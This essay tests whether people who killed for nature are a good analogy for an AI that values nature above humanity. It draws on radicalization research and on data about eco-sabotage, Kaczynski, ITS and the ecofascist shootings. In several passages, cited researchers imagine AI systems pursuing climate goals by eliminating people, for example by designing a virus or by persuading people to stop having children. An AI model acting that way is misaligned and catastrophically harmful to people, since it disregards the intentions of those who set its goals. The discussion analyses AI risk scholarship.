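# Limits of human eco-extremism as an analogy for AI goal failure

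## The comparison and how to test it

The eco-extremist analogy compares people who have used violence on behalf of nature with an artificial intelligence (AI) that values nature above humanity. It usually serves as a warning. Some people with strong ecological values concluded that other people had to die, so a powerful AI with the same values might too. Discussing the comparison requires a few terms from the study of political violence and from the study of how to give AI systems safe aims.

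Eco-extremism is the view that defending wild nature justifies violence against people. A Latin American current of the 2010s called itself "eco-extremism", but it is only one instance of the view. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) gives the example of James Lee, who took a gun and explosives into the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in September 2010. Lee wanted programmes about reversing civilization and wanted people to stop having children. Police snipers killed him when he aimed at a hostage. Ecotage is the sabotage of property for environmental reasons, without the aim of hurting anyone. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* reports that the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front did nearly $43 million of damage in the United States within six years. Ecofascism is a far-right ideology that combines racial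 or national supremacy with the defence of nature.

Ecological holism is the view that ecosystems, species or the biosphere have value beyond that of their individual members. A warden who shoots introduced goats to save the last stand of an island plant acts as a holist would, since only the goats can suffer. Torres traces radical environmentalism to a related idea, biocentrism, the view that humans have no more intrinsic value than any other creature. A person can hold either view without the other, but an argument for killing people seems to require both the holist claim that the whole is worth saving and the biocentrist claim that humans have no special standing.

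An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on an objective, which is the quantity or ranking of outcomes it tries to improve. A car's route planner is a simple optimizer whose objective is travel time, and it compares routes to find the quickest. A language-model agent is an AI that is built on a model trained on text and that plans and acts with tools such as a web browser. Asked to plan the replanting of a river valley, it might look up soil maps, draft letters to landowners and fill in a budget. Its aims come from its training and instructions and are not written down in a single formula.

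Value specification means choosing what an AI should aim at and respect, and stating it through a formula, training data or written principles. For example, a developer specifies a value by writing in a model's guidelines that it should count damage to rivers as well as harm to users. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the work into a normative part, deciding which values to encode, and a technical part, encoding them so that the system reliably acts on them. A mistake in either part can lead to goal failure, which is harm caused by an AI competently pursuing an objective that leaves out or misstates something that matters. Gabriel recounts a small, harmless example in which researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the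 race.

Researchers are already proposing ecological values for AI. *Biospheric AI* (2024) criticises AI ethics as uncritically centred on humans. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that developers must weigh human growth against the welfare of animals and ecosystems. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) discusses "bioaligned" models, which would value living systems for their own sake. It also examines a preference for outcomes that benefit people, the biosphere and the AI's own continued capability together. None of these proposals puts nature above humanity. Such a system might become the AI in the analogy if the weighting were badly wrong, or if training preserved its concern for nature but not its concern for people.

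### Who draws the comparison

In *Agential Risks*, Torres sorts the agents that might deliberately destroy humanity or civilization into five kinds: superintelligence, idiosyncratic actors (such as a school shooter with a grudge against the whole world), ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Ecoterrorists and superintelligence therefore appear on the same list, and Torres also mentions them together in a single sentence of a shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016).

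The list groups agents by what they might do, though, and Torres gives each a different mechanism. Future ecoterrorists would want people gone for the sake of the biosphere. A superintelligence "need not be malevolent"; Torres thinks it more likely to destroy humanity because people were in the way of some goal. The examples are a machine that makes paperclips and one whose goal is to eliminate human sadness, and neither goal is ecological. Torres's typology therefore does not support the idea that a machine would come to think like an ecoterrorist.

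Elon Musk has put forward this idea. On Joe Rogan's podcast in the autumn of 2023, he warned of an AI "programmed by the extinctionists", meaning people who see humanity as a plague on the earth. The Independent's *Elon Musk* reported that his example was Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that the AI "could conclude, like [Knight] did". The Star (2023) quotes the inference that, for anyone who starts to think that humans are bad, "the natural conclusion is humans should die out". Knight is a poor model for an AI that kills, because even if he concluded that humanity should end, his movement asks people to stop having children and, as Torres notes, rejects both violence and coercion.

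Several AI researchers tell a story with a similar ending but a different cause. In a New York Times essay, reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *Stuart Russell reports in the New York Times* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate system, given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, chose to do it by reducing "the human population to zero". Inverse reported a longer version that Russell gave the BBC, in which the machine is forbidden to kill anyone, so it might instead persuade people to have fewer children until no one is left. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 post, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagined that people ask an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus to decimate them, because their instructions left "harm" unclear and humans are the main obstacle.

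Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, gave the newest version in September 2026, with a qualification. According to Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said that a moderately intelligent agent told to cut carbon dioxide would decide to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would see that whoever set the task wanted a better world for people to live in. This qualification matters more for a language-model agent, which has read a great deal about what people mean by their requests, than for an optimizer that has only a number to reduce. But even a language-model agent can understand an intention without being guided by it. Hinton also said that the main concern of present systems is to achieve whatever goal they have.

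None of these three scenarios requires a machine that loves nature or resents people. An essay in Merion West does suggest that a future AI may "be angry with us" for the damage humans have done to the planet and to other species. It also argues, without appealing to anger, that any intelligent being would prefer a stable planet rich in species and renewable resources, and would protect it from those who might destroy it. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, objects to the whole picture of machines rising up, arguing that people attribute to AI emotions and drives that machines lack. That objection, if correct, rules out the anger but not the harm from Russell's climate system, which needs no emotion to cause it.

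A more hopeful analogy is that AIs will preserve humans much as humans preserve nature. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, If Anyone Builds It's companion page to a book on extinction risk, dismisses this as wishful thinking. It argues that human conservation is selective, since pandas attract defenders while giant earwigs die out with little notice, and that an AI's desires would probably not be humanlike. The second reason also weakens the frightening analogy, because if training produces strange and unpredictable drives, there is little reason to expect them to match an eco-extremist's.

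### An AI with ecological aims, or an extremist with an AI

Musk's phrase "programmed by the extinctionists" combines two dangers that the literature on AI risk mostly treats separately: a person who wants humanity gone using an AI as a weapon, and an AI whose own aims lead it to harm people though nobody wanted that. Bengio discusses them under separate headings, attributing the human case to anger, hatred and a sense of injustice, and the machine case to unintended consequences. The overview of earlier work in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a scheme that also lists bad actors separately from rogue AI.

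The eco-extremist analogy applies only to an AI that itself holds ecological aims. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen poses a problem of access and security, and the AI's values matter only as an obstacle to the terrorist. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio describes a borderline case: people who want humanity to disappear could give a powerful model hostile goals of its own simply by instructing it. The analogy covers such a case if someone trained the AI to rank the biosphere above everything else and the AI concluded for itself that it should exterminate people. It doesn't if the instruction was to exterminate people, because the human had already done the reasoning.

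### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people with holistic ecological values turned to killing.
2. Those values, or the reasoning built on them, caused the turn.
3. An AI with such values would share that cause.
4. So an AI with such values may kill as well.

A handful of cases is enough to establish the opening premise. The causal premise is harder to establish, because people who kill for nature have more in common than their opinion of nature. The claim that an AI would share the cause is ambiguous unless the cause is specified.

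One reading of the comparison is the pathway claim, that an AI could come to harm people through a process like human radicalization, in which a person comes to support or use violence for a cause. The factors usually proposed to explain radicalization are grievance, identity, community and despair. The angry machine in the Merion West essay fits this claim.

The other reading, the reasoning claim, is that an AI could reach an eco-extremist's conclusion by the same inferences, without the same psychology. Torres gives a short example. Suppose that the world's wild vertebrates had declined by 52 per cent in forty years, that a mass extinction had begun, and that one species, the American cockroach, was almost entirely to blame. People would exterminate the cockroach. The argument then replaces the cockroach with humanity. It involves no grievance or group, and a machine could in principle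 follow it as easily as a person.

The cockroach argument assumes, without saying so, that cockroaches have no claim against being killed. Most readers accept the extermination because they already believe this, so the step to humans works only for someone who denies humans such a claim too. The argument also ignores every remedy short of extermination. It relies heavily on aggregation, which combines gains and losses to many individuals into one total, so that a large loss to some can be outweighed. It also relies on the absence of side constraints, which are limits on permissible actions that hold however much good breaking them would do. Gabriel thinks that systems trained to maximise a reward may be easier to align with moral theories that add up outcomes than with theories of rights, which gives some initial reason to think the reasoning claim applies to machines.

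Work on human attackers supports a similar division between aims and motives. *Agential Risks* and other early studies of world-destroying agents focused on identities and motives. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* also classifies agents by aim, such as ending civilization or causing human extinction, and finds that aim is largely independent of motive. Torres's article in the Bulletin gives the example of Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, who wanted civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to go extinct. If people's aims are largely independent of their motives, a machine could share an eco-extremist's aim without sharing the motive.

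### How philosophers test an analogy

An argument by analogy takes a feature of a known case, the source, and infers that the case in question, the target, shares it. In the eco-extremist analogy, the source is the violent human, the target is the AI with ecological values, and the feature is killing people. In *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of the philosopher Paul Bartha's book on such arguments, Easwaran calls them much weaker than deductive or statistical ones and says that people use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything better, a description that fits advanced AI.

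Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, compared the source and target of an analogy in a two-column table. Bartha explains the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Known similarities form the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

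Counting the similarities in the table's rows does little to show whether an analogy is sound. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but nobody infers that equal lines gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. Hesse therefore also examined the causal relations within each column. The shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over, and the target must not be known to lack the properties that cause that feature in the source. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

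Bartha thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin had good grounds for predicting that pointed rods would attract lightning because lightning shared many properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no cause that linked them. Which differences are essential also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Bartha instead requires prior association, which is a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the outcome. He also requires potential for generalization, which means there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

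One freezing morning a woman's car will not start, and her neighbour, who owns the same model in the same colour, expects the same trouble with his. To find the prior association, we ask why the first car failed. If the cause was a seven-year-old battery, which gives less current in the cold, then the age of the neighbour's battery is critical, the model hardly matters, and the colour doesn't matter at all. If he replaced the battery last month, the analogy fails, however many other features match. If he cannot remember when he replaced it, its age belongs to the neutral analogy and he needs to check.

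Some features shared by the two cases in an analogy make the predicted outcome less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but life was more likely then because cold hinders it. The eco-extremist analogy has the same complication. A machine without anger lacks something that may drive people to violence, but a machine without fear or disgust at killing lacks things that may hold people back, which would make it more dangerous.

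The strength of the conclusion also matters. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a synthetic compound with a structure like morphine's, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had been known to do. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it relieved pain. The analogy justified running the tests that established his conjecture. "An AI with such values may kill as well" is a similarly modest conclusion. Even an analogy that supported it would not show how probable such killing is.

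Testing the pathway claim requires evidence that grievance, identity, community or despair moves people to violence, and that something in an AI has the same effect. If an AI has no counterpart, the claim fails. The reasoning claim requires that the inferences moved people to violence, rather than justifying a decision they had already made on other grounds, and that an AI would both draw those inferences and act on them. This claim can depend less on human cases, because anyone can examine a chain of inference directly, whether or not it has ever led a person to kill. But the less it depends on those cases, the less the comparison with eco-extremists contributes. To the extent that either claim rests on human cases, it depends on how many people hold ecological values and how many of them have killed.

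## How often ecological values have led people to kill

Nobody knows what share of people with ecological values have killed for them, because nobody knows how many people hold such values. Researchers have counted crimes instead. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, cites a count by the sociologist Michael Loadenthal, who linked 11,562 illegal acts between 1973 and 2010 to environmental or animal-rights activism. Four of these, or about one in 2,900, were fatal attacks. Ted Kaczynski carried out three, and an animal-rights activist, Volkert van der Graaf, carried out the fourth when he murdered the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn in 2002. The share of killers among everyone with ecological values must be far smaller than one in 2,900, because most such people never commit a crime for nature.

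In a 2018 interview with Fletcher Security Review, *Contemporary Questions on Eco-terrorism*, Loadenthal said he had searched more than 280 sources, such as police reports, industry lists, news coverage and the activists' own records, and coded each incident for 22 variables, including casualties. He said his master dataset held more than 27,100 incidents over 38 years, well above the figure that Fleming cites. The larger total would make killing even rarer unless the additional incidents included deaths, which seems unlikely because Loadenthal said in the same interview that the movement had never been a threat to life.

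Some experts have told Loadenthal that he is too close to the activists he studies. This criticism matters less for killings than for most of what he counted. A sympathiser might describe an arson too kindly, but a murder is hard to leave out because there is a body and a police file. Records are more likely to miss glued locks and broken windows, and adding those would lower the fatal share further. Murders that nobody has claimed are harder to classify. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, treats the February 1990 killing of Hyram Kitchen, dean of the University of Tennessee's veterinary school, as an assassination linked to animal rights, and notes several earlier threats by extremists. Kitchen's death is not among the four fatal attacks that Fleming takes from Loadenthal.

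*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) examined 1,069 incidents in the United States between 1970 and 2007. It classed 17 per cent as terrorist and found that the attackers overwhelmingly targeted property. In Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), the political scientists Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde divide these incidents into 933 attacks on facilities, 55 bombings or explosions, 44 armed assaults, 30 unarmed assaults, three assassinations and four incidents of unknown type. According to Fleming, animal-rights activists carried out all three assassinations, and radical animal-rights groups were more than five times as likely as environmental extremists to target people.

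Animal-rights activists mostly care about individual creatures that can suffer, while radical environmentalists care about species and whole ecosystems. The environmentalists are the ones whose values resemble those of the AI in the analogy, and they attacked people less often. This may be partly because laboratory experiments are done by named scientists, while no single person is responsible for the loss of a forest. But the figures don't support the idea that valuing wholes above individuals makes people more violent.

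Two other counts are consistent with this picture. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde found 5,578 criminal acts by animal-rights activists worldwide from 2003 to 2010, two thirds of them vandalism and none of them an assassination. Their source was a magazine that relied mostly on activists' own reports, and few people would report a murder there, so the zero is weak evidence by itself. The political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff later built a database of more than 1,300 incidents and conducted more than 150 interviews for a 2026 book on American radical environmentalists. In American University's *No Compromise in Defense of Mother Earth*, he says the movement never killed anyone, although the authorities ranked radical environmental and animal-rights activists as the leading domestic terrorist threat after the September 2001 attacks.

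### Why the saboteurs spared people

Fear of prison explains some of this restraint. Carson interviewed 25 activists and found that they weighed both the legal penalties and the morality of an act. Prospect's *The great schism in eco-activism* (2026), a review of Zeitzoff's book, reports that arson, vandalism and sabotage by American environmentalists fell sharply after 2003, when law enforcement agencies had jailed dozens of activists. But the saboteurs were already avoiding harm to people in the 1980s and 1990s, even though some were willing to burn down buildings. The Earth Liberation Front required anyone acting in its name to take "all necessary precautions against harming life".

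Taylor (1998), in *Religion, violence and radical environmentalism*, suggests that this restraint came from the activists' beliefs. They tended to feel that the earth and all life are sacred, which Taylor thought made terrorism less likely. If so, the reverence that led people to sabotage bulldozers also discouraged them from harming the drivers. This complicates the causal premise that ecological values, or the reasoning built on them, led people to kill, because some of those values seem to prevent killing. A developer who gave an AI a concern for ecosystems but no reverence for individual lives would be copying only part of what these activists believed.

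Luck also helped keep the number of deaths low. In May 1987 a tree-spike, a piece of metal that saboteurs hammer into a trunk to ruin saws, nearly killed a timber worker named George Alexander. The injury caused an outcry both inside and outside the environmental movement. According to Carson, after such injuries one group gave up the tactic, while another advised its members to place spikes high enough to do no further harm. Neither response suggests that either group wanted anyone to die, but a person who spikes trees accepts some risk of killing someone.

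Loadenthal's data end in 2010, a year before a Mexican group began bombing scientists in the name of wild nature. They also cover only two movements, so they could miss someone who killed for nature without belonging to either.

### Kaczynski's motives

Fleming uses the name "Peaceful Environmentalist Thesis" for the generalization that environmental activists do not kill people. Each apparent exception matters because there are so few. Van der Graaf is a doubtful one, because he said he killed Fortuyn to protect Muslims from political persecution. Kaczynski is harder to dismiss, because his bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, and he named "wild nature" as his ideal in the manifesto that American newspapers published in September 1995.

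To decide whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist, Fleming compared his ideology with radical environmentalism, green anarchism and right-wing ecologism. He compared their structure (which concepts are central and how they fit together) and their sources (whose ideas Kaczynski drew on). A strong match on both would make Kaczynski a clear counterexample to the thesis, while a weak match on both would mean he was not an environmentalist. A match in structure alone would make him an idiosyncratic environmentalist but still a fairly strong counterexample, and a match in sources alone would make him a weak counterexample.

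Earlier writers relied mainly on the manifesto and the facts of Kaczynski's life. Fleming read copies of the papers the FBI took from Kaczynski's Montana cabin in 1996, including journals, drafts and unpublished essays, as well as his prison letters and a second archive that opened in 2021.

Fleming first rejected two quick ways of dismissing the case. Kaczynski's lawyers had blamed schizophrenia, but he found little evidence of delusions. The prosecutors had argued that the ideology was a cover for hatred, and they quoted a 1971 journal entry in which Kaczynski gave his motive as "simply personal revenge". But in the rest of the entry, Kaczynski aimed that revenge at the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what it was doing to human freedom. Other critics thought he had added the manifesto's passages about nature to win readers, but he had complained about human control of wilderness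 in a letter of February 1969, more than 25 years before the manifesto.

Kaczynski was therefore sincere about wild nature, but, unusually, he valued it for the freedom it gave people. In a 2004 letter he wrote that people can experience wild nature better on abandoned land, even after logging or mining has ravaged it, than in a national park, where there are rules and supervision. On abandoned land a person can kill small animals for food, build a shelter and "get off the leash". Someone who mainly wanted ecosystems to flourish would be unlikely to prefer such land to a park.

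The manifesto's central ideas are psychological. Kaczynski believed that people need goals that take effort to reach, and that industrial society has made survival so easy that they pursue hobbies, careers and activism instead. He took this idea from the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman, and much of his criticism of technology from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. He had been sending bombs for nearly a decade when he first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group of the time, in about 1987, so environmentalists cannot have led him to start. He later read radical environmental publications and apparently used one of them to select some of his targets.

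He also rejected the concern with overpopulation common among people who want to protect nature by force. He thought the population would fall once the industrial system was gone, and he advised revolutionaries to have as many children as they could.

Kaczynski conceded that a rational, comprehensive plan might one day solve environmental problems. Fleming's most persuasive argument is that Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy the technological system, because careful management of nature is the opposite of wildness. Many radical environmentalists, by contrast, might accept technology if they thought it would save the wilderness. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski's motives were anti-technological and that his ideology was at most distantly related to environmentalism.

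Someone who believes that nature has value only while nobody controls it could dispute this and count Kaczynski as an environmentalist. He does fit the definition of eco-extremism, because he himself justified violence in the name of wild nature. Either way, he is a poor precedent for an AI with an ecological objective, because a powerful machine that managed the biosphere for the biosphere's benefit is close to what he most wanted to prevent.

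### The group that called itself eco-extremist

Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish name) appeared in Mexico in 2011 and became the best-known part of the movement that called itself eco-extremism. *On the margins of terrorist propaganda* (Torres-Soriano, 2026) traces the group through the texts it published from 2011 to 2020, including at least 100 communiqués. In the group's first attack, on 27 April 2011, a package bomb seriously injured an employee of the Polytechnic University of the Valley of Mexico. A few months later, a bomb at the Monterrey Institute of Technology injured two academics.

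At this stage the group had a recognizable purpose, which it said was to halt the advance of the "techno-industrial system". It copied Kaczynski by sending bombs to researchers, and particularly targeted those who worked on nanotechnology. Kaczynski wrote to the group in 2012 and dismissed its view of revolution as naive.

The group soon abandoned this purpose. In a 2012 communiqué it rejected equality, solidarity and revolution, and called animal liberation mere sentimentality. In 2014 it joined about a dozen smaller groups in an alliance called Wild Reaction, which lasted about a year. In mid-2017 a package bomb in front of a church in Mexico City seriously injured a man who picked it up. Days later an ITS cell claimed it as an attack on an "indiscriminate target". From then on the group boasted of harming public transport passengers, churchgoers and passers-by, all of whom it now considered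 part of the system.

Many of these boasts were false. In November 2011 ITS claimed to have shot a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, but the police found that common criminals had killed him. Between 2016 and 2018 it claimed several more murders of people linked to Mexican universities, and the authorities refuted every one. Torres-Soriano's history of the group includes serious injuries but no death that the authorities attributed to ITS.

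Some attacks under the group's name were real. *El lobo solitario*, a work in the University of Chile's repository, links a Chilean named Camilo Gajardo to four bombings and describes parcel bombs marked "ITS". One target was Óscar Landerretche of the state copper company Codelco. Gajardo chose other victims at random. A document from the Chilean judiciary (Poder Judicial) describes him leaving a bomb at a bus stop in Santiago in the late morning of 4 January 2019. El Sur's *Gobierno anuncia querella por bomba en la capital* (2022) reported that he was sentenced to 45 years in prison.

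It is doubtful that such a group pursues an ecological objective. An ecological objective ranks outcomes by how well nature fares, so someone pursuing one has reason to ask whether an attack will help nature. ITS stopped asking this and sought no revolution, better future or public sympathy. In 2014 it explained an attack by saying that "we wanted to", and it did not claim that maiming a man outside a church would save any forest. Torres-Soriano concludes that violence had become an end in itself for the group, a way of expressing hatred.

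ITS still venerated mountains, rivers and thunder in its writing, and it dedicated its attacks to every species that progress had wiped out. BioBioChile's *¿Qué es el Eco-extremismo?* (2017) reproduces a passage from the group's blog in which the writer wants humanity annihilated because it is nature's greatest enemy, which is also the conclusion of the cockroach argument. A person can kill to avenge nature without expecting to improve it, much as someone might avenge a dead friend. So members of ITS may have had ecological values without having an ecological objective. Propaganda is uncertain evidence of motive, and Torres-Soriano set out to study the group's texts, not the psychology of its members.

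ITS, the group most closely associated with the word "eco-extremism", is a particularly weak model for a machine that optimizes an ecological goal, because the group in its later years took pride in not caring about results. An optimizer would drop an attack that did nothing for its objective.

### The ecofascist shootings

Fleming attributes three massacres to self-described ecofascists. In 2019, one gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and another killed 23 at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. In 2022, a third killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. These attacks killed far more people than all the incidents in Loadenthal's data. If ecological values caused them, they are by far the strongest evidence for the analogy.

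The choice of victims suggests otherwise. The gunmen went to places where they expected to find Muslims, Hispanic people and Black people. Someone killing to relieve pressure on the biosphere would have little reason to choose victims by race or religion. Fleming quotes the writer Kiernan Christ, who observes that such attackers choose the same people and places as other right-wing terrorists, and leave oil pipelines and hydroelectric dams alone. The Drift's *The War on Ecoterror* cites a journalist who counted the word "environment" only four times in the El Paso gunman's text of about 2,500 words and found no solid argument in it linking immigration to environmental damage.

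Fleming warns that leaving ecofascists out of the count because they are not really environmentalists may commit the "no true Scotsman" fallacy. In the standard example, a man insists that no Scotsman puts sugar on his porridge. When someone shows him a Scotsman who does, he replies that no *true* Scotsman would. No evidence can now count against his claim, so no one can learn anything about Scotsmen from it. The Peaceful Environmentalist Thesis would be just as empty if its defenders disowned every environmentalist who killed.

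Fleming excluded Kaczynski only after comparing his ideas and their origins with those of environmentalists. He thinks excluding ecofascists would require the same comparison, but he does not make it. That comparison might well count against excluding them. The Drift argues that treating the "eco" in ecofascism as a pretext hides a long connection between parts of the environmental movement and hostility to immigrants. Zeitzoff found the same history in his research, including environmentalists who borrowed arguments from Madison Grant, an early twentieth-century conservationist and eugenicist. Right-wing ecologists care about population and the natural world in ways that Kaczynski did not, so they may have a better claim to the label than he did.

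A rough comparison suggests that the gunmen's ecological beliefs were neither necessary nor sufficient for their attacks. Right-wing terrorists with no interest in ecology have attacked the same kinds of people, so racism seems to have been enough to produce such attacks. Radical environmentalists who don't share the racism have committed thousands of crimes but almost no killings. The comparison doesn't rule out that alarm about the environment made some of the gunmen readier to act. The shootings support the opening premise if it means only that some killers had ecological values among others, but they are much weaker evidence that those values led them to kill.

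### People who wanted fewer humans

Pentti Linkola, a Finnish ornithologist who fished for a living and died in 2020, comes closest to the person the analogy describes. He was a deep ecologist, someone who believes nature has value apart from its usefulness to people, and he founded a trust that buys forest to protect it. He also wrote that only "extreme violence" could weaken a social order bent on destroying the world. He compared the earth to an overloaded lifeboat and held that someone had to reduce the number of people aboard by force. Fleming writes that, by Linkola's logic, the life of one endangered owl is worth more than a billion human lives.

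Linkola fully accepted this reasoning and published it, but he killed nobody and kept working as a fisherman. Perhaps the reasoning alone does not move people to violence, or perhaps he held back because he knew that one man with a gun could not noticeably reduce the world's population. If he held back because he lacked power, his example offers little reassurance about an AI system that has it.

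Other people have endorsed killing without carrying it out. The founders of Deep Green Resistance, a radical environmental group, argued that lethal violence was justified and even necessary to prevent an ecological catastrophe, but Fleming found no sign that the group had acted on this. Carson recounts a 2003 dispute in which the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman pointed to 36 Earth Liberation Front communiqués that alluded to targeting people, and Taylor replied that there was no clear evidence of any lethal attack. When a gunman shot the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024, some of Zeitzoff's contacts were excited, and one veteran activist called the shooting "great". Prospect noted in May 2026 that environmentalists had not since turned to killing. Violent talk is evidently much more common in this movement than violence, and has been a poor predictor of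 it.

Linkola wanted a much smaller human population, but Les Knight and other supporters of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want there to be no humans at all, so that the biosphere can recover. Their only method is voluntary childlessness, which is harmless, and their motto is "May we live long and die out". Even someone convinced that the world would be better without people can accept a side constraint against killing or coercing them, and wanting human extinction gives that person no reason to break the constraint as long as they are willing to wait.

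In May 2025 a man who also opposed human births set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. He objected that nobody consents to being born and that life brings suffering, and he showed no comparable concern for nature, so his agreement with Knight about having children does not make him an eco-extremist. He belongs, if anywhere, with those who act on behalf of individuals that suffer, such as the animal-rights activists.

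Fleming ends with a much weaker claim than the thesis he set out to test. He thinks we can say with confidence only that many environmentalists have a strong aversion to violence against people. He traces this aversion to a view of nature as a community whose members depend on one another. Kaczynski saw nature as a struggle for survival in which killing is normal, so his own killing seemed natural to him. Fleming considers it possible, even likely, that some environmentalists will kill in future, and he expects this to depend on which view of nature prevails among them. On this account, whether environmentalists kill depends more on what they believe nature is like than on how highly they value it.

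## What moves people from belief to violence

Pentti Linkola believed that someone had to reduce the human population by force, but he went on fishing for a living. Researchers have mostly studied this gap between belief and violence in other movements, but their findings bear directly on the causal premise that ecological values, or the reasoning built on them, led people to kill. If something besides belief separates believers who turn to violence from those who don't, an AI that shared the belief would have only part of the cause.

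Four factors recur in explanations of political violence. Grievance is a person's belief that someone has wronged them, or people or things they care about. Identity is the part of their sense of self that comes from belonging to a group or cause. Community is the people, in person or online, who share the cause with them. Despair is the loss of hope, either for their own life or for success by lawful means.

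A first hypothesis is that grievance, identity, social ties and despair each contribute to violence in a different way. Suppose a woman wants to stop a company from logging an old forest. Grievance makes the company her target and gives her a reason to think it deserves harm. Her identity as a defender of the forest makes prison easier to face. Her friends in the movement approve of what she plans, and one of them knows how to build an incendiary device. In her despair, she has stopped believing that petitions or lawsuits will save any of the trees, so she sees no alternative to violence.

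### Opinion and action

After the attacks of September 2001, researchers and police tended to describe radicalization as a series of stages. The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed a staircase that began with a sense of injustice and ended with seeing enemy civilians as less than human. Analysts at the New York Police Department described four stages, ending with planning an attack. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) object that such models treat the move from radical belief to radical action as one more step, when it is the step that most needs explaining.

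Their own model separates opinion from action, with a pyramid for each. The opinion pyramid has people who do not care about a cause at its base, then sympathizers who believe in the cause but do not justify violence, then people who justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal moral obligation to commit it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who stay within the law and radicals who break it, to terrorists who attack civilians. Everyone has a place on both pyramids, and people can skip levels as they move up or down. Linkola was near the top of the opinion pyramid but no higher than an activist on the action pyramid.

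McCauley and Moskalenko justify this separation by observing that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. They get this figure from two rough numbers. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and in Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Each country has perhaps hundreds of jihadist actors, and 500 is 1 per cent of 50,000.

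This is good evidence that most people with radical opinions are inactive, but poor evidence for the exact percentage. A poll measures opinion at one moment, so it cannot show that the other 99 per cent will never act. Telling a pollster that bombing is sometimes justified is also a weak sign of commitment, and the share who act may be much higher among people who feel a personal duty to fight. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) also puts the share below 1 per cent, but it cites McCauley and Moskalenko for this figure and offers no separate count.

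The figure also does not show that ideas make no difference, because a cause can greatly raise the risk of a rare outcome and still leave almost everyone exposed to it unaffected. In a hypothetical population of one million adults, 50,000 justify violence and 500 commit it, and 250 of those 500 attackers come from the 50,000. Then 99.5 per cent of the people who justify violence commit none. Yet they are still about 19 times as likely to commit it as everyone else, because the other 250 attackers come from a group of 950,000.

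The same gap between thought and action exists outside politics. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45 per cent of college students reported suicidal thoughts while 5 per cent had attempted suicide, and up to 91 per cent of students reported having imagined killing someone. We therefore need to explain why a few people who share Linkola's opinions act on them, rather than why most harm nobody.

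Some people also act before they hold the ideas. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman traced the family and friendship links of 172 participants in jihad against the West. He gave examples of men who joined a militant group through relatives or friends and adopted its ideology afterwards. The causal premise, which puts belief before action, is false for these men. Wolfowicz and colleagues think that they are exceptions, and that most people who commit political violence approved of it first.

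### How people come to act

In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (2008), Moskalenko and McCauley argued that terrorism emerges more from conflict between groups than from individual psychology. Their 2011 book, *Friction*, expanded their list of mechanisms, using case histories from Russian revolutionaries under the tsars to al-Qaeda.

Several of the mechanisms work on individuals. A person may want revenge for harm to himself or his family, or feel outrage at harm to a larger group or cause. He may follow a friend or lover who is already involved. He may want status and excitement, or an escape from personal problems. He may come to violence through a series of acts, each only slightly worse than the last. Losing a job, a home or a circle of friends strengthens all of these mechanisms, because it opens a person to new people and ideas.

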